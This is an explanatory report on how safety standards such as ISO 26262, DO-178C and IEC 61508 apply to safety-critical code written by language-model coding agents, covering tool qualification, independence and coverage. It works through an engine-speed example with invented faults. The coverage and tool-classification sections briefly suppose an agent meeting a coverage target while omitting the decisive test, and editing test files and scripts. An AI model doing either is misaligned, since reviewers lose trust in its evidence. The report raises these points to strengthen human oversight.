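# Assurance Methods for Safety-Critical Software Written with Language Models

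## How safety-critical software is made, and what coding agents change

Safety-critical software is software whose defects can injure or kill people. It operates the brakes of cars, the flight controls of aircraft, the arms of industrial robots and the valves of chemical plants. Anyone who deploys it needs assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system has the properties claimed for it. Engineers developed most of today's assurance methods for code that people wrote by hand or that predictable generators produced from design models. Large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and code and generate both on request, now write some safety-critical code. This raises the question of which older methods still justify the same confidence, and what must supplement or replace the others.

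Most of this software sits inside a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of such a system. Sensors measure speed, temperature or the view from a camera; a control unit runs the software; actuators carry out its commands by moving an arm or adjusting a valve; and a communication network links them all. The physical side makes the software harder to get right. A correct answer that comes too late can be as bad as a wrong one, the hardware mixes components with different interfaces and timing, and the surroundings change in ways that nobody can list in advance. A car also cannot undo a wrong braking command the way a web shop can refund a wrong charge.

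### Hazards, risk and integrity levels

Each industry has its own safety standard, and the car industry's is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary, reproduces the standard's basic definitions. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm that arises when the system malfunctions. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and safety is the "absence of unreasonable risk". So a safe system may still contain faults and carry some risk, and somebody has to judge how much risk is reasonable.

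That judgement starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, which *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes for cars. Engineers take a malfunction, such as an engine delivering unrequested torque, and list the situations in which it could occur. They rate each resulting event for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm). The same surge of torque gets different ratings in an empty car park and at a pedestrian crossing. They then use a table in the standard to convert the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Only an event with the worst rating on all three scales gets ASIL D. Events below level A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary good practice.

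An integrity level is a grade based on how much harm a failure could do, and it determines how much rigour the standard requires. Other industries use similar grades, called SIL in general industry and DAL in aviation.

The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), grades the rigour of the work instead of measuring how often the software fails, because engineers have no reliable failure rate for a fault they have not found. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error as a value or state that differs from the correct one, and a failure as the loss of the intended behaviour. Hardware develops faults at random as it ages, and engineers can estimate the rate. Code does not wear out, and a fault in it exists from the day somebody writes it. The fault has its effect whenever the triggering conditions occur, which may be on the first drive or after ten years. Engineers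 therefore rely largely on looking for faults carefully, and the integrity level sets how much care they take.

### From hazard to tested code

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V, in which each step on the way down has a matching check on the way up. On the way down, engineers turn each hazard into a safety goal, for example that the engine must never deliver torque unless the driver requests it. They derive technical requirements from the goal, divide these between hardware and software, design the architecture, and then design and code the individual units. On the way up, they test each unit against its design, the assembled software against the architecture and its requirements, and then the finished vehicle against the safety goals.

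Verification checks that the software meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that the requirements and the finished system fit the real need. Both are necessary because software can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if a requirement is wrong. Engineers also maintain traceability, which means recording links from each hazard and requirement to the code and tests that address it, so that the whole chain can be inspected. They present the evidence in an assurance case (called a "safety case" in ISO 26262), a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

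Much of the value of a check depends on who or what performs it. Independence means that a person or tool that did not produce the work, and does not share its sources of error, does the checking. The arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose two checks each miss one fault in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, the probability that both miss the same fault is the product of the separate probabilities:

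P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If the two checks fail independently, together they miss one fault in ten thousand. If both rest on the same misunderstanding, that figure no longer holds, and the pair may do hardly better than one check alone. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying error defeats two or more safeguards at once. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. The system misses any error that shifts both readings by a similar amount. Using two different designs helps against some common causes, but it does not guarantee independence.

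### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, write code, run tests and act on the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop of one such product into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked for a range check on engine speed might search the project for the sensor's data type, write the function, compile it, read any compiler errors, fix the code and repeat until the tests pass. Developers have adopted these tools quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

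Makers of embedded software, the kind built into a device, have been more careful. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that were evaluating generative AI. The companies were experimenting with agents for implementation, compiling, testing and deployment, while engineers still validated the output. A participant from a machinery company said a developer "cannot just take the code, needs to rewrite it". Practice has probably changed since the study appeared in January 2026.

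Research tool chains already cover the design side of the V-model and much of the testing side. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) describes one from the Technical University of Munich in which language models turn requirements into architecture models, code, test scenarios and rules for safety checks. For an automatic emergency brake, a language model wrote the component that calculates the time to collision and the one that decides whether to brake. A conventional generator used a design model, already checked by other software, to produce the code connecting the components. In simulation, the assembled system braked for a stationary obstacle.

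Petrovic and Knoll estimate that the approach speeds up engineering work at least tenfold. They also report that around 80% of results were usable with models run on local machines, and around 90% or more with commercial ones. These figures combine results from quite different tasks, and some of the experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Even so, if up to one result in ten is unusable, a person or a tool still has to check every result.

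The evidence is weakest for hazard analysis, where mistakes spread furthest. For the SAFARI benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave nine language models real industrial cases of unintended engine torque and compared their answers with those of certified safety engineers. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but they did much worse at tracing how the malfunction leads to the hazardous event and at assigning the ASIL. The best score for tracing was 0.20 out of 1. For assigning the ASIL, the best macro-F1, which weights rare and common levels equally, was 0.261 out of 1.

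When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models marked 41.0% of genuine ASIL A to C cases down to QM, up from 14.9%. An engineer who accepted such a low rating would apply too little rigour to everything that followed, and no later test of the code would reveal the mistake. The benchmark covers only one type of malfunction, and stronger models have come out since.

Agents change the established process in at least two further ways. A model's output can vary between runs and between versions, as Sun and Staron point out, so an auditor who repeats the original request may get different code. A single model may also work on both sides of the V, so the same misreading of a requirement may affect both a function and its tests, resulting in a common-cause failure.

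Faster development also puts pressure on safety assurance. AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners, expects AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks for vehicle software in the long term. Jan Reich, head of safety engineering at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute in the project, sees little use in much faster development if the safety case lags months behind (Fraunhofer IESE, 2026).

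### Three certification principles

In *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) use three principles from established certification practice to answer how much of the old discipline should be kept after this change.

The principle of human responsibility requires that every engineering decision be traceable to a responsible person. It allows a language model to collaborate within a certifiable workflow but not to develop software without human control. Bucaioni and colleagues would treat each automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify that its result is correct.

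"Independent eyes" means that experts who took no part in the design carry out verification and validation. This principle has a direct counterpart in ISO 26262, which assigns a degree of independence to each assessment.

In human-first design, developers treat ethical, legal and social concerns as constraints from the start and aim to build systems that work with people. This is much broader than the scope of ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

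Bucaioni and colleagues criticize assurance for often relying on "post hoc explainability or audit measures", which are applied after the code is written. They instead propose "assurance as interaction", in which people oversee development as it happens and intervene in real time. Verification would run continuously, and assurance cases would stay current as generated code changes the system.

This vision paper contains no experiment, and it leaves open what an intervention would look like in practice and how many faults it would catch. Its complaint applies only loosely to conventional safety engineering, because the V-model already pairs each design step with a check. It applies better to an agent that can go from requirement to passing tests before anyone reviews the work.

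Under the proposal, an engineer who steers an agent from hour to hour takes part in the design, so by the principle of independent eyes someone else should verify the result. That check is still needed even though the engineer can catch faults early by working with the agent.

### An example: the engine-speed check

Faults can arise in different ways even in a small function. The following example, with invented faults, is adapted from a prompt that Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) published in *Generation and Verification* from their work with the automotive company AUMOVIO. The original prompt asks for a function at ASIL D, the highest automotive safety level, and includes a requirement that engine speed stay within the "operational range of 800 to 6000 RPM during normal operation". In the simplified version, a coding agent must write a function that accepts every speed from 800 to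 6000 revolutions per minute (rpm), inclusive, and flags all others. The correct test raises an error if `rpm < 800` or `rpm > 6000`.

Fault A is a coding error. The agent writes `rpm >= 6000`, so the function rejects exactly 6000 rpm when it should accept it. The requirement is correct but the code doesn't meet it, which is the kind of fault verification is meant to find. The function handles every other speed correctly, so a test suite that doesn't include 6000 will pass.

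Fault B is a mismatch in units between the software and the sensor. The sensor reports in quarter-rpm units, so 800 rpm arrives as the number 3200, but the code reads the number as plain rpm. It therefore accepts true speeds from 200 to 1500 rpm instead of 800 to 6000. An engine cruising normally at 2000 rpm triggers an error, and one about to stall at 300 rpm does not. The function's code is identical to that of the correct one. A test that feeds it the numbers 800 and 6000 passes, because whoever wrote the test made the same assumption about units.

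Fault C is in the requirement. Its author forgot that a car with a stop-start system switches its engine off at a red light, where 0 rpm is normal. Code that follows the requirement raises a false error at every such stop. If the car responds to the error by blocking a restart, the driver is stranded. Verification against the written requirement doesn't reveal the fault, because the code meets that requirement. Finding it takes validation, or an engineer who knows how the car behaves and questions the requirement.

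### When each method acts

The available methods reach such faults at different moments, and the moment limits what they have to work with.

| When | Method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes code | Tool qualification | Gathering evidence that engineers can rely on a development tool where they do not otherwise fully check its output |
| While the agent writes | Human approval and review | People deciding what the agent may do and whether to accept its code |
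| While the agent writes | Automatic checking and formal verification | Compilers, rule checkers and tests, and machine-checked mathematical proof that code or a model of it satisfies a specification |
| While the agent writes | Intervention | A person or program stopping or correcting the agent partway through a task |
| After the code is finished | Explanation and audit | People reconstructing what the code does and how it came about |
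| Once the software runs, in simulation or in service | Runtime monitoring | A separate program watching the system and reporting or reacting when it breaks a stated rule |

Some methods fit more than one row. For example, engineers can repeat a review or a proof on finished code. Independence has no row because any of these checks may or may not be independent. The assurance case has no row either, because engineers can begin it when they identify the first hazard and must revise it whenever the software changes.

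## What the standards require of the software

The main safety standards were written before coding agents came into use. Most of their requirements concern the software and the evidence for it, so they apply equally to code from a person, a conventional generator or a language model. For aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that companies are responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

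### The main standards compared

| Standard | Industry | Grades, lowest to highest | How the grade changes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Civil aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | More objectives apply, and more of them need independence |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Stronger methods become recommended or highly recommended |
| IEC 61508 | General industry | SIL 1 to 4 | Stronger techniques, and a more independent safety assessment |
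| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A, B, C | More steps of the development process become compulsory |
| EN 50716 | Rail | Basic Integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | Stronger techniques, and stricter separation of roles |

The aviation and automotive letters run in opposite directions, so Level D is the lowest aviation level that carries any objectives, while ASIL D is the highest automotive level. An aviation level depends on the severity of a failure's effects, whereas an ASIL also depends on exposure and controllability. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, no official table converts one into the other. A supplier therefore needs separate evidence to sell an aircraft-certified component to a car maker.

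Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers the software stages of the V-model (ISO, 2018). For many of these stages, the standard has a table of methods graded by ASIL. A company may use a different method if it can justify the choice.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 also requires a more independent safety assessment at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation. EN 50716, which replaced the European rail standard EN 50128 in 2023, divides the work among roles such as implementer, tester, verifier and validator, and restricts which of these roles one person may combine.

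IEC 62304 prescribes fewer techniques. Its Class C, for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, requires a detailed design for each software unit, but the standard sets no target for how much of the code the tests must exercise.

### How DO-178C sets its objectives

DO-178C is formally optional. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a manufacturer may show compliance by other means. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce data showing that it has done so.

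An objective states a result, for example that the source code complies with the requirements it implements. The manufacturer chooses the activity that achieves the result, subject to the authority's approval. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee deliberately kept the objectives independent of any technology and put guidance on particular techniques into supplements. It wrote three supplements, on design models, object-oriented programming and formal methods, and allowed for more to be added.

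| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, possibly with serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 26 | 2 |
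| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The totals for the upper levels agree with the level-by-level analysis in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which was done at NASA for the FAA. In that analysis, Level B adds three objectives on compatibility with the target computer (the one that will run the software in the aircraft), three on verifiability and one on test coverage, which raises the total from Level C's 62 to 69. Level A adds one more on test coverage and one on compiled code that cannot be traced to the source code, for a total of 71.

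Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, three more than the table at each level. Three objectives on liaison with the certification authority apply at all four levels, and counting them as requiring independence would explain the difference. Both counts rise by 13 from Level C to Level B, and Holloway and Graydon name 13 such requirements.

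High-level requirements state what the software must do, and the team derives them from the system requirements. The number of objectives they must meet increases from Level D to Level B. At Level D they must comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and be accurate and consistent. At Level C they must also be verifiable, follow the project's written standard and contain accurate algorithms. At Level B they must also be compatible with the target computer. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project team that tracked these seven objectives in a management tool, which showed the number of supporting items and the percentage complete for each.

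The number of objectives rises most between Levels D and C, by 36. At Level C, the standard first sets objectives for the source code and for low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly.

### Independence and traceability

Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the developer of an item checks it. A tool may replace that person if it does equivalent work. At Levels C and D, only quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its own plans, needs independence. At Level C, an engineer may therefore review code they wrote or had an agent write. At Level B, another person or a suitable tool must check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

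*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the traceability chain at Level A, which runs from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code. Engineers trace it forwards to show that every system requirement has code and test cases, and backwards to show that every piece of code serves a requirement.

Backward tracing is especially useful with coding agents, which can add behaviour that nobody requested. Suppose an agent writes the engine-speed check and includes a line that ignores all readings for two seconds after start-up. The line may be sensible, but no requirement calls for it. The team must either delete it or write a requirement for it. DO-178C calls such a requirement "derived", and developers must pass it to the engineers responsible for system safety, since it could introduce a new hazard.

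### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. DO-178C requires a stricter measure at each level from C to A. The decision in the engine-speed check, `rpm < 800 or rpm > 6000`, has two conditions, and three tests are enough to meet all the measures.

| Speed tested | `rpm < 800` | `rpm > 6000` | Error raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | true | false | yes |
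| 2000 | false | false | no |
| 7000 | false | true | yes |

Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must also make each decision as a whole come out both true and false. The tests at 300 and 2000 rpm do this without ever making the upper-limit condition true.

Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Only the first condition changes between the tests at 300 and 2000 rpm, and only the second changes between those at 2000 and 7000 rpm. The result changes both times. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination.

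Fault A, the mistaken `rpm >= 6000`, passes all three tests, so a suite can achieve full MC/DC and still miss it. A test derived from the requirement would catch the fault, because "800 to 6000, inclusive" suggests testing both limits. DO-178C describes such boundary tests as an activity, but Holloway and Graydon point out that its activities are only suggestions. An agent told to reach 100% coverage could do so and omit the test that would catch the fault, so someone has to review the choice of test cases as well as the coverage figure.

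### The engine-speed check at Level D and Level A

If the same function protected an aircraft engine, the evidence would depend heavily on the level.

| Evidence | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | High-level requirements, traced to the system requirements | Low-level requirements as well, with independent checks of both |
| Source code | No objective | Independent check against the low-level requirements, plus conformity to a coding standard |
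| Tests | Based on high-level requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs | Based on low-level requirements as well |
| Structural coverage | None | Statement, decision and MC/DC, each with independence |
| Compiled code | Compatible with the target computer | Also verification of any instructions that no source line explains |
| Records | Configuration management and quality assurance | The same, with stricter control of more documents |

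At Level D, the FAA does not count the source code as part of the type design data, the official description of the approved product. An agent could write the function and nobody would have to read the code, provided the function passed its requirement-based tests and the team met the other objectives. At Level A, somebody has to account for every line. The original car function is at ASIL D, where ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC.

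Software at Level C and above must follow a coding standard, such as MISRA C++, a set of rules that exclude error-prone uses of the language. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applies this requirement unchanged to model-written code.

Fault B, the mismatch in units, can go undetected at either level. Tests on the target computer will reveal it if the input comes from the real sensor, but not if a simulator feeds in plain rpm.

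DO-178C cannot guard against fault C at any level, because the requirement itself is wrong. Holloway and Graydon conclude that correct software can count as safe under the standard only because a separate safety process supplies sound requirements and assigns the right level. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are a well-known example of bad requirements. Software pushed each plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, largely as its requirements specified.

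Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C and its supporting documents rarely explain why a given set of objectives is sufficient. In a 2015 paper reprinted with the study, Holloway noted that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software failure. He added that it is hard to predict whether this success will continue without knowing the reasons for it. This difficulty applies to coding agents because the safety record comes from software that people wrote or predictable tools generated, so it can't show how well the same objectives catch a language model's mistakes.

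### AI inside the product and AI used to build it

Much of the recent work on AI in safety standards concerns machine learning inside the finished product, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. People often mistake these documents for rules on coding agents, which pose a different technical problem. When an agent writes a function, it produces ordinary source code that an engineer can read, test and trace to requirements. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or more numerical weights, and the FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that designers cannot trace these to higher-level requirements.

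The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. That entry applies to a running system that uses AI to correct its own faults, not to engineers using AI to write software.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI systems inside road vehicles. Its clause on tools covers the frameworks and software that engineers use to build the AI model. A language model that writes conventional braking code is outside the document's main subject.

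The aviation counterpart is ED-324, also known as ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service, and only up to Level C. Conventional software in the same aircraft remains under DO-178C, whether a person or a language model wrote it. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on the draft. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

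In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, mainly for AI with a role in operations. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in September 2026. In the same paper, the agency took the position that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

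Other documents address AI as a development tool more directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, and TS 22440 builds on it. The FAA's roadmap scheduled two drafts for late 2024, a policy statement asking applicants to disclose early any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents, and a memo of considerations for AI used in developing airborne equipment. The roadmap also gave high priority to research on language models for coding, testing and tracing requirements. It said the models might do this work more reliably than people, but warned that they can invent material.

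The general standards change slowly. The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, is still current, though ISO has marked Part 6 for revision. The third edition of IEC 61508 has been in preparation for years. Until a new edition applies to a project, engineers who use coding agents have to follow rules that do not mention these tools.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that an AI agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act therefore covers coding agents, but that alone brings few duties. The heavy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, mainly AI used as a safety component of a regulated product or for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment.

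A coding agent that writes braking software is not a component of the brakes. Nannini and colleagues do not class coding agents as high-risk, and they list two laws for them. One is Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires transparency towards people who deal with AI or its output. The other is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and applies if the agent's code goes into one. That law exempts cars, certified aviation equipment and medical devices, which have their own security rules, so it matters most for industrial equipment. The company that supplies the underlying language model has separate duties under the AI Act, and these do not pass to a manufacturer that only uses the agent.

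The legal position changes if the manufacturer builds AI into the product as a safety component. Even then, the Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly through their own sector laws, which is why EASA is writing aviation specifications.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 does not require a manufacturer to supervise an ordinary coding agent in this way, but it is a reasonable checklist for doing so. EASA warns in its guidance that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

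An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### What coding agents put under strain

Agents don't change most of the technical requirements. Engineers can still test the code against its requirements, measure coverage, enforce a coding standard and trace each line, and an agent may make some of this easier. But three established requirements become harder to meet.

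The question of who is legally responsible is settled. The FAA treats AI as a tool that is "not accountable for anything" and holds the designer responsible. The practical difficulty is that an engineer who signs for code should understand it well enough to defend it, but agents can produce code faster than anyone can read it. None of the five standards limits how much code one person may approve in a day.

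Independence is harder to establish because the rules assume that the developer is a person. If an engineer directs an agent and then reviews its code, the engineer is arguably the developer, so the review would not count as independent at Level A or B. If a second agent based on the same model reviews the code instead, the reviewer is nominally separate from the developer, but both agents may misread the requirement in the same way.

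DO-178C requires configuration management even at Level D, so that engineers can recreate an exact version of the compiled program from its source files, years later if necessary. The team must control the compiler too, because two versions of it may produce slightly different programs. The standard does not require whoever wrote the source to be able to write it again identically, which no human programmer could do either. An agent's code stays fixed once the team has placed it under configuration control, so the variable output of language models is less of a problem for repeatability than it might seem.

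The problem arises when the agent's output serves as evidence, such as a model's review used to show that the code complies with its requirements. An auditor may want to repeat that review, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then. Aircraft stay in service for decades, far longer than most commercial language models remain available.

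## When a language model must be qualified as a tool

A compiler can translate a correct program wrongly, and a test tool can report a pass for a test that failed. Safety standards address this risk by requiring tool qualification when a team relies on a tool's output without fully checking it. One team may therefore use a coding agent without qualifying it, while another that uses the same agent differently would need qualification evidence that is very hard to produce.

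EASA applied this rule to AI in its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Neither spot checks nor an agent's approval of its own code counts as full and independent verification. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA expects it to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper contributes to an international discussion and has no legal force, but the established standards already treat ordinary tools in much the same way.

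### Classifying the agent under ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 turns the rule into two ratings, as Iskande explains in *ISO 26262 Essentials*. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction of the tool could not introduce or fail to detect an error in safety-related work, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection rates the team's confidence that some other measure will prevent the malfunction or catch the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2 and anything less TD3. Together the ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL), which the software company itemis sets out as follows.

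| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1. The name "tool confidence level" is misleading because the level describes a particular use of the tool, not its quality. In *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, Siemens warns against vendors who advertise that a tool has "achieved" a TCL. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, sums up TCL1 as "don't trust the tool; check correctness of outputs". It adds that TCL1 can cost more than qualification when people must check the outputs by hand.

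Suppose the engine-speed function from the running example is developed at ASIL D. The agent's code goes into the car, so the agent's impact is TI2. An engineer who did not direct the agent compares every line with the requirement. The team also tests 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 rpm, and runs the function on the target hardware with the real sensor. The review and the boundary tests should catch fault A (the mistaken `>=`), and the sensor run should catch fault B (the wrong units). The team can therefore reasonably argue for TD1, which makes the agent TCL1. Fault C does not affect the rating, because the author of the requirement made that mistake before the agent started.

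If the team drops the review and lets the agent write the tests as well, the impact is still TI2. But if the agent misreads the sensor's units, the mistake can enter both the code and the tests, and no one else checks either. The detection rating therefore falls to TD3, and the agent becomes TCL3. If a separate engineer wrote the tests from the requirement, the team might argue for TD2 and TCL2, though those tests could still miss behaviour that nobody requested, such as a line that ignores the sensor for two seconds after start-up. The standard requires qualification at both TCL2 and TCL3.

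The TD1 argument is harder to make for a coding agent than for a compiler, because a compiler produces one kind of output in a known place. An agent with access to the project can also edit test files, build settings and scripts, so the team has to check everything the agent changed, not just the requested function. The argument also applies only to the workflow it was made for. Siemens notes that even a slight departure from a certified design flow voids the certification, so a team that removes one check has to classify the agent again.

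Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA have carried out such a classification for a tool that uses language models to check the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) estimate that a full manual review would involve tens of millions of pairs of documents and take tens of thousands of engineering days. The tool looks for requirements that are wrong, incomplete, inconsistent or badly broken down, but cannot edit them.

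Di Miscio and Saracino divided the tool's processing into eight phases, five of them deterministic, two hybrid and one dominated by language models. They identified four kinds of error that could reach the user: malformed input, malformed output, false alarms and missed defects. Because a missed defect could hide a faulty requirement, they rated the tool TI2. They rated error detection TD1, citing safeguards in the tool, rules for its use and later development work that should reveal the same defects. They therefore expect TCL1, provided nobody uses the tool's findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

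That condition may be hard to maintain. NVIDIA wants the tool because people cannot review everything, and Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency after missed defects as a risk. They tune the tool to raise too many alarms rather than too few. If engineers started reading only the requirements it flags, the others would lose a human check that the TD1 rating partly depends on.

### Aviation and general industry

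Rapita Systems explains that DO-178C requires qualification when a team uses a tool to meet an objective without verifying the tool's output. The qualification process follows a companion document, DO-330. According to AdaCore, DO-330 is independent of any industry, and each industry sets its own criteria for choosing among five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. Civil aviation combines three criteria with the software's level to choose the TQL.

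| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error, with no such further reliance | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

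If the engine-speed function is Level A aircraft software and the team meets every verification objective for the code the agent writes, the agent needs no qualification. If the team drops the code review and relies on the agent instead, criterion 1 applies and the agent needs TQL-1. The agent's developer would then have to build and verify it about as rigorously as Level A software, starting from requirements for the tool itself.

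DO-178C sets no objective for source code at Level D, so a team can skip the code review. The agent should still need no qualification, provided the team carries out the verification that Level D does require.

An agent that only reviews code needs much less stringent qualification. If it checks Level A code against the low-level requirements and nobody repeats the check, criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough. If the team also uses a clean review to justify running fewer tests, criterion 2 applies and raises the level to TQL-4. Even TQL-5 requires the team to state what the tool must do and show that it does so in the environment where they use it. This is manageable for a program that enforces a fixed list of coding rules, but much harder for a language model that must detect any departure from any requirement.

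IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor with no code generation, produces nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the program. A coding agent is therefore a T3 tool. The standard calls for evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or manual. Without that evidence, the team must control the failures that the tool's faults could cause. A comment published with Iskande's article reports that the people revising IEC 61508 are trying to make output checking a more explicit alternative to qualification.

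### The accepted routes to qualification

For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods: confidence from past use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development of the tool to a safety standard. The choice depends on the ASIL. The compiler maker TASKING lists the first two as highly recommended at ASIL A and B. At ASIL D, it lists validation and development to a safety standard as highly recommended and the other two only as recommended. Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard at TCL2. The two accounts agree for a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, which is the agent's classification if its output is not reviewed.

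Popular coding agents have produced huge amounts of code, but Iskande explains that past use supports confidence in a tool only if it had the same purpose and comparable use cases, operating environments and functional constraints. Having written millions of web pages is little evidence that an agent can write interrupt handling for a brake controller. Past use also counts only if somebody would have noticed the errors, because a product with an undetected unit mismatch looks like a success.

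Model updates weaken this route further. Siemens rejects claims that a certificate covers all future versions of a tool, because the supplier must at least reconsider the reasoning behind the qualification after any change. A coding agent's version includes the model, its standing instructions, its tools and the files it is allowed to read. A team can freeze most of these, but if it rents the model over the internet, the supplier may change or withdraw it. The accumulated experience then applies to a tool the team no longer has.

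An assessor evaluates the development process by comparing the supplier's way of working with a recognised standard. This is feasible for the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that runs its commands. It is harder for the model itself, which comes from training, because its commercial supplier usually keeps the data and much of the method secret. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes that in machine learning, no low-level design links the requirements to the training process and the model's weights. Even with access to the data and method, an assessor could therefore confirm that the supplier followed its training plan without learning whether the model handles units correctly.

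Developing a model to a safety standard presents the same obstacle, because the supplier would have to specify the model's behaviour and verify it against that specification. Siemens considers this method indirect even for ordinary tools, because people do not always follow an audited process. It prefers to validate its tools, and repeats the validation regularly as it releases new versions.

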